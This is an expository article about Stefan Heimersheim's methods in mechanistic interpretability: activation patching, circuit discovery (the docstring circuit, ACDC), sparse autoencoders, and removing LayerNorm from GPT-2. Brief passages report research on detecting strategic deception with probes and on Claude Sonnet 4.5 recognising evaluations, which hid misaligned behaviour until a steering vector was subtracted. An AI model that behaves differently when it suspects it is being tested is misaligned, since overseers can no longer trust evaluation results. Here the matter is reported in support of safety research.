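# Stefan Heimersheim's work on methods for mechanistic interpretability

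## Heimersheim's career, his aims and the terms his work uses

Stefan Heimersheim is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. A language model learns its rules in training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. No one can say how the finished model works. Some people in the field want to find out for the science, and many hope to judge whether an AI system is safe by looking inside it. Most of Heimersheim's work concerns methods for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, or for identifying the units it computes with.

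Heimersheim came to mechanistic interpretability from cosmology. According to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, he has a Cambridge PhD in astronomy with a focus on 21 cm cosmology and Bayesian inference. The 21 cm signal is a faint radio emission from neutral hydrogen. Astronomers want to measure it because galaxies only partly show where the universe's matter is. Galaxies form only under certain conditions, and the faintest ones go unobserved, according to *The First Billion Years*, UKRI's public record of his studentship.

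In the winter of 2022 he joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety research then named the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, where Neel Nanda supervised him. The tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* and *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* both came out of that cohort. By July 2024 he was on the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. There he worked with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and Marius Hobbhahn on detecting strategic deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. ML Anthology's page *Heimersheim, Stefan* lists the resulting paper under ICML 2025. He later worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now a member of technical staff at Google DeepMind.

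### From tokens to logits

These models are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a good model continues with "basketball". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are six. It looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and one that researchers in the field often study, that vector holds 768 numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Any number or vector that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

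A layer of GPT-2 has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working at "of" compares a vector computed there with vectors computed only at "of" and earlier tokens. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at "of". Researchers write "head 1.4" for head 4 of layer 1, counting from zero. The second part is the MLP, a feed-forward network that treats each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are its neurons. A step called LayerNorm rescales the vector that each part takes from the stream to a standard size.

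In the example, an early head could copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", MLPs there could retrieve facts about Michael Jordan, and a later head could copy the sport to the position of "of". Many researchers believe something like this happens, with the MLPs recalling the facts, but the details need to be tested by experiment.

All these contributions add up. Just before the output, the stream at "of" equals

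final vector = token and position vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

Because of that additive form, it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed. After a last LayerNorm, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. To measure how well the model predicts, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. If that token is "basketball", the value is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

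### Circuits, features and superposition

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for much of one behaviour and follows an understandable algorithm. If the story about Michael Jordan were correct, the two heads and the MLPs in it would form a circuit.

Circuits describe which parts of a network perform a computation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this person is an athlete". Researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems too few for a model that handles athletes, French grammar and Python code. But it has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a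 network uses these overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions.

The price is interference. Write an activation as a sum a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction, of length one, and each f is that feature's strength. Reading off feature j by projecting a onto its direction gives

a · dⱼ = fⱼ + (the sum, over all other features i, of fᵢ times dᵢ · dⱼ).

The second term is noise. It stays small as long as few features are active at once, so superposition depends on sparsity. Heimersheim insists on distinguishing between storing many features in this way and computing many functions with few neurons, at least for transformers.

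If features overlap, researchers cannot identify them by looking at one neuron at a time. The standard method for separating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns an activation into strengths for thousands of latents, each matched to a direction, and its decoder adds up the directions, scaled by those strengths, to rebuild the activation. In a common version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name it. Judging by SAEs, GPT-2 represents only about 30 to 100 features at a time.

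### The search for "true features"

An SAE's latents may describe a model's activations well without being the units the model computes with. In a 2024 note, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, Heimersheim explained why this could happen. An SAE solves a compression problem. In small toy models whose only task is to compress features, its solution matches what the model does. But a language model has a different task, and the best way to compress its activations may not be the way the model uses them.

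He gave two hypothetical cases. In the first, a team trains a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, then trains an SAE on that model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE will probably produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax. Heimersheim would call this latent a feature of the dataset, because the syntax was absent from the model's training data and the model has no direction dedicated to it. The second case matters more for safety. An SAE trained on a model playing the board game *Risk* might produce a latent for strategic deception, even though the model has only a broader feature for power dynamics and its deceptive moves in that game happen to cluster. Anyone who used the latent to detect deception would miss cases where the same broader feature led to deception elsewhere.

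Heimersheim wants to find what he calls "true features" (or "model-features"), the abstractions the model computes with. He proposed a test for them in which someone gets five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and must pick out the real ones. They can use the model and at most one prompt, but not the dataset. He granted that people who use SAEs only as a tool for describing or steering activations need not pass this test. The test is for those who claim that an SAE shows how the model represents the world.

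Understanding every circuit in a model may be out of reach. Heimersheim regards his experiments with perturbed activations as a possible shortcut, because listing the features active at a given moment may be easier than tracing how they interact. He wrote that, given a theoretical reason to think the list is complete and the abstraction is right, this would be "close enough to mind-reading" to give substantial confidence in a model's alignment. His hope depends on a guarantee of completeness that no existing method provides.

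In a short note in the summer of 2026, Heimersheim addressed the worry that a method developed on GPT-2 will fail on the models that matter, particularly if those models start to use concepts no human has. He wants unsupervised methods, which take no human concepts as input and rely on mathematical structure. An SAE, for instance, relies on the assumption that sparse combinations of features are the best compression of the activations. Some of his own work relies on the assumption that the directions a network computes with are local optima of sensitivity, meaning that the network's response to a small push is larger or smaller along them than along neighbouring directions. Either assumption might fail some day, but if one of them held for GPT-2, 3, 4 and 5, he sees no reason why it should fail for GPT-6 just when GPT-6 acquires alien concepts.

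He concedes that methods that start from human concepts, as many supervised ones do, will probably break when a model develops non-human features, which is the worst time for them to fail. He also concedes that methods hampered by complexity, such as full circuit analysis, will get gradually worse as models get larger, though researchers would probably notice the decline.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to a method that has already worked on several generations of models. It is still an open question whether any method finds true features in even one of them. The coincidence could also have a cause, since a new architecture or training procedure might change a model's concepts and its mathematical structure together.

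One reader raised a more basic objection, that true features may not be in activation space at all, and that a trained model may contain leftovers from training that match no ideal set of features. Heimersheim replied that the argument against activation space applies mostly to methods that depend on a dataset. He agreed that no network will be clean of leftovers, and said that "we don't know yet" whether this is fine or a major problem.

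### The pragmatic alternative

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now picks problems that bear on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real aim. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, and normally to check after about two weeks of free exploration whether an idea is leading anywhere. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Heimersheim commented on drafts of the written version some months before he joined Google DeepMind.

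The leading example came from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a vector for "this is an evaluation" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, after years of investment, did no better than this simple vector. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might itself carry concepts linked to misalignment, but doubts that this explains the result.

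The team's experience with SAEs also supports this. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and afterwards could not say how much a better score mattered. It learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs did help find things nobody had thought to look for.

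Heimersheim shares much of this disappointment. He doubts that SAEs find a model's own units, and he wrote in 2026 that the community "vastly overestimates the state of the field". The DeepMind team concluded that the work had lacked a task to test it against, while Heimersheim thinks it lacks a principled account of what a feature is. Nothing reportedly broke when researchers scaled SAEs up to frontier models, which fits his argument about scale but leaves open whether the SAEs had found the right units.

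The sharpest disagreement is over which models to study. The DeepMind team leaves GPT-2 small and toy models off its list of settings that are reliably worth studying, because an investigator can too easily end up explaining quirks that will not generalise. Much of Heimersheim's work uses such models. The Sonnet case is strong evidence that a partial understanding can be useful, but it does not settle the matter, because suppressing one known behaviour is a different task from listing everything a model is representing, including what nobody thought to ask about. The team says that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several and that basic science may well occasionally bring huge benefits, though it thinks too many researchers are already drawn to basic science.

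Some people argue that if AI systems will soon automate AI research, there is no time for a research programme that needs decades. Heimersheim replies that automation would also fit decades of interpretability research into that shorter time. Interpretability should be about as easy to automate as other AI research, perhaps easier since hardware limits it less, so it would speed up by a similar factor. The progress he has in mind is new fundamental ideas rather than larger SAEs. He accepts that some other work, such as evaluations and governance, becomes more important when time is short.

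His readers found gaps in this argument. AIs would get the extra research time, but humans would still have to understand the results well enough to direct the AIs. Nobody knows whether the speed-up would come before the danger, or whether the AIs would do the work honestly. If timelines are short, one commenter would cut the priority of research that needs a massive speed-up by roughly a factor of three, but would not drop it.

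### Mentoring and open problems

Heimersheim has done much of this research with people newer to the field. In 2024 he mentored a team at LASR Labs, a research programme, on whether SAE features match theoretical predictions. For SPAR, another mentoring programme, he supervised Sean Fillingham, David Quarel, Andrew Gordon and Xavier Poncini on a project titled "Attempt to fully sparsify a toy LLM". Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* listed him as a mentor while he was at FAR.AI. His call for applicants to Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship offered two projects on "fundamental or pragmatic interpretability", so he was open to supervising either kind. He expected most applicants to have spent more than 40 hours on related work, but encouraged researchers from other fields, such as neuroscience postdocs, to apply with less. Having watched mentees repeat his own habits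 as a PhD student, he advises choosing plots for a paper that are easy to explain, because a convoluted metric makes readers wonder whether the obvious one failed.

He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a broad survey of the field by about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT. The survey is a poor guide to Heimersheim's own views. Apollo Research, which compiled it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, warned that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any single author.

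*A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research's Interpretability Team*, from July 2024, is more revealing about Heimersheim's aims because it names who proposed each idea. In one of his entries, he returns to the problem of true features. He proposes verifying SAE features from the model's weights, to show that they belong to the model and not only to the data.

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A latent for mathematics might split into several, including one for "topology in a maths context". Heimersheim also wanted to know whether such narrow latents are true features or composites, in this case of "topology" and "maths". If they are composites, a larger SAE produces more latents without getting any closer to the model's basic units.

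In his third entry, he calls for an account of one small language model from first layer to last, for instance a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Researchers usually analyse one layer at a time, and each analysis produces its own set of directions, so the units found in one layer may not connect neatly to those in the next. He proposed looking for a description in which each unit interacts with only a few units in the neighbouring layer. He has also expressed doubt about studying models this small, because they may rely on statistics about which two or three words tend to follow one another. If so, researchers would learn little about how larger models work from a complete explanation of a small one.

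## Locating a circuit with activation patching

Heimersheim began by explaining single behaviours rather than whole models. His main tool was activation patching, which overwrites some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different prompt to see which of them matter for the behaviour. Other researchers had already used the technique for several years under names such as causal tracing and interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) collects what the two had learned from using it, including several ways to misread the results.

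Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know which parts of it handle the landmark. The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one fact, here "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to patch, for instance the output of one MLP.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
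4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for every MLP layer.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. When the model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode the landmark, but also that the text is in English and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation, an older technique that sets an activation to zero, destroys all of this information, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. To find where the model keeps track of the language, researchers would instead patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro". Patching can't detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that make the answer a country.

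Heimersheim and Nanda advise first patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then single attention heads and MLPs, and finally using path patching. Path patching changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. This can distinguish a head that affects the model's output through a second head from one that affects it directly while the second head only amplifies the signal.

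Heimersheim's earlier tutorial, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, carries out the same steps in under 50 lines of code. It uses TransformerLens, Nanda's library for reading and editing a model's activations. Given the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", GPT-2 small predicts "Hart". The code also runs the model on a version with "Carroll" in place of "Hart" and stores the activations. It then overwrites the residual stream at one position with the stored vector, and repeats this for every position at 13 depths, before the first layer and after each of the twelve. Each time, it records the logit of "Hart" minus the logit of "Carroll".

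Patching shows where the model holds information about each name. Information about the surname stays at its own token until around layer 10, when most of it moves to the final position. Information about the first name, "Alex", moves to the "Hart" token in layer 4, so that position then records which name came before it. In a smaller two-layer model, Heimersheim could assign the steps to individual heads. Head 0.2 writes the first name into the surname's position, and head 1.6, working at the second "Alex", uses that record to find the surname and copy it. This is an induction circuit, a common mechanism for continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

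### Noising and denoising

Activation patching uses a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and an altered version called the corrupted prompt. In noising, researchers patch corrupted activations into a clean run and look for patches that break the behaviour. In denoising, they patch clean activations into a corrupted run and look for patches that restore it. The two methods can identify different components, even though they look like the same experiment run in reverse.

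A circuit might have three components, A, B and C, with only C connected to the output. C works in an AND gate only if both A and B are clean, while in an OR gate it works if either is clean.

| Circuit | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C each break the behaviour | Only C restores it |
| C = A OR B | Only C breaks the behaviour | A, B and C each restore it |

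Denoising A has no effect in the AND gate because B is still corrupted, and noising A has no effect in the OR gate because B is still clean. Noising therefore finds the whole AND gate in one pass and denoising finds the whole OR gate, so running only one of them may miss two of the three components. (The guide's closing sentence on the OR gate has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

In transformers, an attention head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers disable one of the heads that copy the name, a backup head that normally does little partly compensates, so the original head looks less important than it is. Its effect can usually still be detected because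 the compensation is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up about 70% of the lost contribution.

Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. Say a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising only the neuron's output fully restores the behaviour, even though the head is still corrupted, because the clean value we pasted in already contains the result of the head's work. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the related worry that a component may seem critical under patching when it only gathers or amplifies signals from upstream. To address this, they swap weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version to find where training stored the ability.

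### What to measure

Most patches change the output only partly, so the choice of metric can change which components look important. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so, ignoring the final LayerNorm, the logit difference is the sum of the components' contributions. Components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. However, a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

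The log-probability of the right answer avoids that mistake but stops rising once the model is nearly certain. It also can't distinguish a head that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. Probability has both problems and is not linear in the logits, so the same contribution can look negligible or decisive depending on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.15% to about 1.1%, but one of 15% to about 57%.

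Accuracy is an even cruder metric. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what the model needs to answer correctly, accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever head happens to change the answer. It is more useful for checking a finished circuit, since whether the model gets the answer right is what we wanted to explain. Calculating a metric takes little compute compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several.

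### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Jett Janiak applied these ideas in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, published in 2023, before Heimersheim's time at Apollo. The model is one of Nanda's small open-source models and has attention heads but no MLPs. They chose the docstring task because the four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model could not. This comparison turned out to be a poor guide to the task's difficulty, because three-layer models with MLPs could also do it.

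A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function. One common style lists the function's arguments in order, each after `:param`, so the next name is easy to predict. The model got about 75% of simple cases right, but it could have done so in several ways, such as counting lines or avoiding names already listed, so Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to make those shortcuts fail. In one prompt, the function takes `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`, while the docstring describes only `state` and `size` before the next `:param`. The right answer is `shape`, because it follows `size` in the definition. The model's accuracy on these prompts was 56%.

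Their metric was the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, over batches of 50 prompts. They used three corruptions, each of which removes one piece of information:

- **Random answer:** a random word replaces `shape` in the definition.
- **Random definition:** random words replace `state` and `size` in the definition, but not in the docstring.
- **Random docstring:** random words replace `state` and `size` in the docstring, but not in the definition.

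Noising the residual stream with the first corruption showed that the model needed the answer at the position of `shape` until layer 3, and after that only at the final token, so something in layer 3 must have copied it there. Patching individual heads pointed to heads 3.0 and 3.6. At the final token, both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the correct one.

The second and third corruptions showed how heads 3.0 and 3.6 select the right argument. The second traced information about `size` through the definition. Head 1.4 copies it to the comma after `size`, and head 2.0 moves it from the comma to `shape`. The position of `shape` then contains information about the name before it, much as the position of "Hart" did about "Alex". The third corruption showed that head 1.4 also acts as an induction head at the final token, where it finds the previous `:param` and copies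 the name that followed it, which is again `size`. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then look for the argument that came after `size`, and they copy `shape`.

Head 1.4 attends more to the more recent of the two earlier `:param` tokens. Unexpectedly, swapping the position vectors of the two names barely changed this bias. The bias came from head 0.4, which spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens. That attention is spread more thinly at tokens further into the text, so the head's output indicates a token's position. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names reversed head 1.4's bias.

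The patching experiments did not reveal head 0.4 or head 0.2, which the induction step needs, because both heads depend on things that the corruptions left unchanged. The choice of replacement words also matters. Heimersheim and his collaborators once swapped `param` for `arg`, assuming the two were equivalent, and were confused by the results until they noticed that head 0.2 treats `param` specially. Heimersheim said he generally had more success with noising, but that they ran nearly every experiment in both directions.

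For the final test they noised every head except eight: the four that carry the names (1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6), the two that head 1.4 relies on (0.2 and 0.4), and two helpers, 0.5 and 1.2.

| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

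Researchers often summarise such a test as the share of performance recovered. With chance as the zero point, the eight heads recover 64% of the full model's performance. But removing two heads improves the full model, and the same eight recover only 45% of that improved performance. A circuit with eleven heads outperforms the full model, which would put recovery above 100% even though useful heads are plainly still missing. Researchers can therefore raise the score by leaving out harmful components instead of finding helpful ones. Such harmful components, called negative heads, also appear in other circuits, and Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved. Comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's is a partial remedy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this, and it is zero when the two match and penalises deviations in either direction. However, the KL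 divergence also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

### Head 1.4 outside docstrings

Head 1.4 had two roles in a single prompt, so in November 2023 Janiak, Chris Mathwin and Heimersheim examined how many it has elsewhere. They used 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave about five million attention patterns. The head most often attended to the last few tokens. Many patterns fitted none of the researchers' categories, including a frequent one in which the head attends from one line's indentation to an earlier, deeper indentation.

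They then tested whether three of these behaviours matter by forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text at the relevant position. The share of correct top predictions fell from 93% to 25% on induction prompts and from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts. On prompts where the head attends to the previous tokens, it fell only from 100% to 80%, but the mean probability of the correct token fell from 0.87 to 0.40.

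A label such as "induction head" may describe only a fraction of what a head does if the label comes from one narrow task. The three researchers made little progress on how one head switches between behaviours. They suspect that using one head for several behaviours saves parameters.

### Automating the search

Patching by hand takes many experiments, most of which follow a routine. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC that automates this routine. Heimersheim, then at Cambridge, was one of the paper's five authors.

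ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each component it tries cutting every incoming edge in turn, by replacing what flows along it with the value from a corrupted run. If H is the graph so far, H′ the graph without that edge and G the full model, it discards the edge for good when

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

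The threshold τ determines the size of the circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a larger number, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The ACDC paper checked the algorithm against known circuits on five tasks, including the docstring task. There, at a threshold of τ = 0.095, ACDC found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. It also found head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only to improve accuracy, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the rest of the circuit. It missed head 1.2, which has a minor supporting role and appeared at lower thresholds. Because this version of the graph did not separate token positions, it could not distinguish head 1.4's two roles.

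Conmy and colleagues also tested the manual circuit more strictly than the researchers who found it could, because those researchers had no software for cutting individual connections.

| Version of the model | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Manual circuit, only the proposed connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
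| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC using logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

A negative logit difference means that, on average, some wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one. The eight heads do better than chance, but the 37 connections in the simple explanation do not reproduce the behaviour by themselves. This is also a problem for evaluating ACDC, because the benchmark gave it credit for matching those connections. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of "ground truth" is not fully reliable. The versions of the circuit that perform the task well are larger, and nobody has explained them edge by edge.

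ACDC was also sensitive to its settings. Replacing KL divergence with each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for docstrings, improved its results on docstrings but worsened them on two other tasks. ACDC also tended to miss negative heads. In the circuit for "John and Mary", it recovered them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that researchers had not found by hand.

### Would another search find the same circuit?

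Many later methods replace individual patches with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all of them at once. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes it as a standard part of automated circuit discovery. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable the resulting circuits are by resampling the prompts 100 times and repeating the search on each sample. On average, two of the circuits shared only 56% of their combined edges. The approximation causes some of this variation, but effects measured with exact patching also varied. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean.

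Rewording the prompts may matter even more, though the evidence conflicts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They doubt that a single circuit exists for a whole task. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, but they did not paraphrase the subject-verb task. Heimersheim and Janiak found their circuit on one docstring format, so it may not apply to other formats.

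A harder problem is that a search may return a circuit where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects reports that circuit discovery and other causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It attributes this to overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, as in the OR gate but on a much larger scale. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

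In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on a trained network and on one with scrambled weights, using a task that requires induction. All the methods reproduced the trained network's outputs better, which is reassuring, but two alternatives to ACDC also had some success on the scrambled network. The danger of a method succeeding on a random network seems small for the docstring circuit, because such a network would not have the 56% accuracy that needs explaining. Overdetermination is a more serious worry, because the accuracy test cannot rule out that a different set of heads would have done as well as the eight.

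## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 and perturbing its activations

Circuit analysis treats a model's output as a sum of contributions from its heads and MLPs. LayerNorm complicates this because it rescales the residual stream before any component uses it. In 2023, Heimersheim and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, independently noticed that the residual stream vector gets longer as it passes through the model, which may be a side effect of LayerNorm. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or about 4.9-fold in all.

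Their favoured explanation is that a transformer can't easily delete old information. To remove a vector v, a component would have to add −v at the right size, but its input is the rescaled stream, which doesn't show how large v is. It can, however, write new information slightly larger than the old, so that the old information counts for less after the next rescaling. The weights partly support this. The matrices through which attention heads write to the stream grow at about the same rate as the heads' outputs, and the outputs of MLPs fed random inputs of a fixed size do too from layers 30 to 43.

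Heimersheim and Turner could not trace the growth in the MLPs to any single weight matrix. The random inputs also produced much larger outputs than real ones, so the test did not closely match normal operation. In some other models the residual stream shrinks in places, which surprised them. They had some evidence of how the growth happens but could only guess why.

### Replacing LayerNorm with a constant

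For a residual stream vector x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Researchers can absorb μ, γ and β into the neighbouring weights because those steps are linear. They can't do this with the division by σ, because σ depends on everything in x.

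Suppose removing one head lowers σ from 2 to 1.8. Every other component's contribution then rises by 11%, even though those components haven't changed. Almost every component affects almost every later one through σ, but researchers usually treat σ as fixed.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ in the model with a constant, its average measured on 16 prompts. This is plausible because σ is similar for most tokens. It is much larger for the first token and the end-of-text marker, so he used a second constant for those.

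Freezing σ everywhere at once damaged GPT-2 small beyond repair. Freezing it gradually worked, although the loss sometimes jumped to about 20 before recovering. His best run went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model for 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place. Each step uses about half a million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
2. Freeze the LayerNorms before the MLPs, one layer every 20 steps.
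3. Freeze those before the attention heads, starting with the inputs that determine where a head attends. The inputs that determine what it copies come afterwards because they proved more fragile.
4. Freeze the final LayerNorm, just before the logits.
5. Drop the special constant for the end-of-text marker, then for the first token, and fine-tune until step 1,200.

A run of about this length takes two hours on one GPU. Heimersheim compared the resulting model with a copy of GPT-2 small that he fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

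| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The model without LayerNorm beats the original on OpenWebText only because it had extra training on that data. Its loss is higher than the fine-tuned control's by 0.034 on OpenWebText and by 0.050 on The Pile, a more varied text collection. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible of four endings, adds little information because all three models score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

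He did not expect anyone to accept this tradeoff in a commercial model. He wanted researchers to have a capable language model that is easier to analyze, and argued that understanding any such model would be a major success. It was unclear whether findings from it would also apply to the original GPT-2.

### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) describes removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Luca Baroni, Joachim Schaeffer, Galvin Khara and Marat Subkhankulov did the experiments, and Heimersheim coordinated the project and mentored them.

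An early version of their procedure worked on GPT-2 small but not on larger models. To stabilise training, they added an auxiliary loss:

λ × the average over all tokens of (σ of that token − σ̂)².

Here σ̂ is the average σ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the model to give every token a similar σ, so that replacing σ with a constant does less damage.

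On a filtered version of The Pile, the models without LayerNorm had losses only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it, and the gap was smallest for GPT-2 XL. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control models, so LayerNorm seems to provide a slight but lasting benefit.

On the unfiltered Pile, however, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a tiny number of sequences must account for the high average. The filter had removed sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as control characters. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the model is extremely overconfident on a few of these sequences. This may be because LayerNorm would shrink an unusually large vector and the constant that replaced it can't. The model may therefore be unreliable on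 text unlike its fine-tuning data.

The models without LayerNorm are also more confident on ordinary text. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons", whose large output vectors raise all logits about equally. This leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged but increases σ. Because LayerNorm divides by σ, the differences between logits shrink and the model becomes less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest of these neurons raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. LayerNorm therefore has at least one identifiable function in GPT-2, even though the model works without it. The loss of this mechanism probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence.

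The new models let the team test how much error LayerNorm causes in standard interpretability methods. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component's output contributes directly to a logit. It multiplies that output by the matrix that produces logits, using the σ from the original run. Calculating the exact direct effect requires subtracting the component from the final residual stream and recalculating σ. In the original GPT-2 small, the average difference between the estimate and the exact effect, over all attention heads, was 49% of the average effect. Without LayerNorm, the difference was necessarily 0 because the two calculations become identical. The 49% is the more useful result because researchers routinely apply direct logit attribution to models with LayerNorm.

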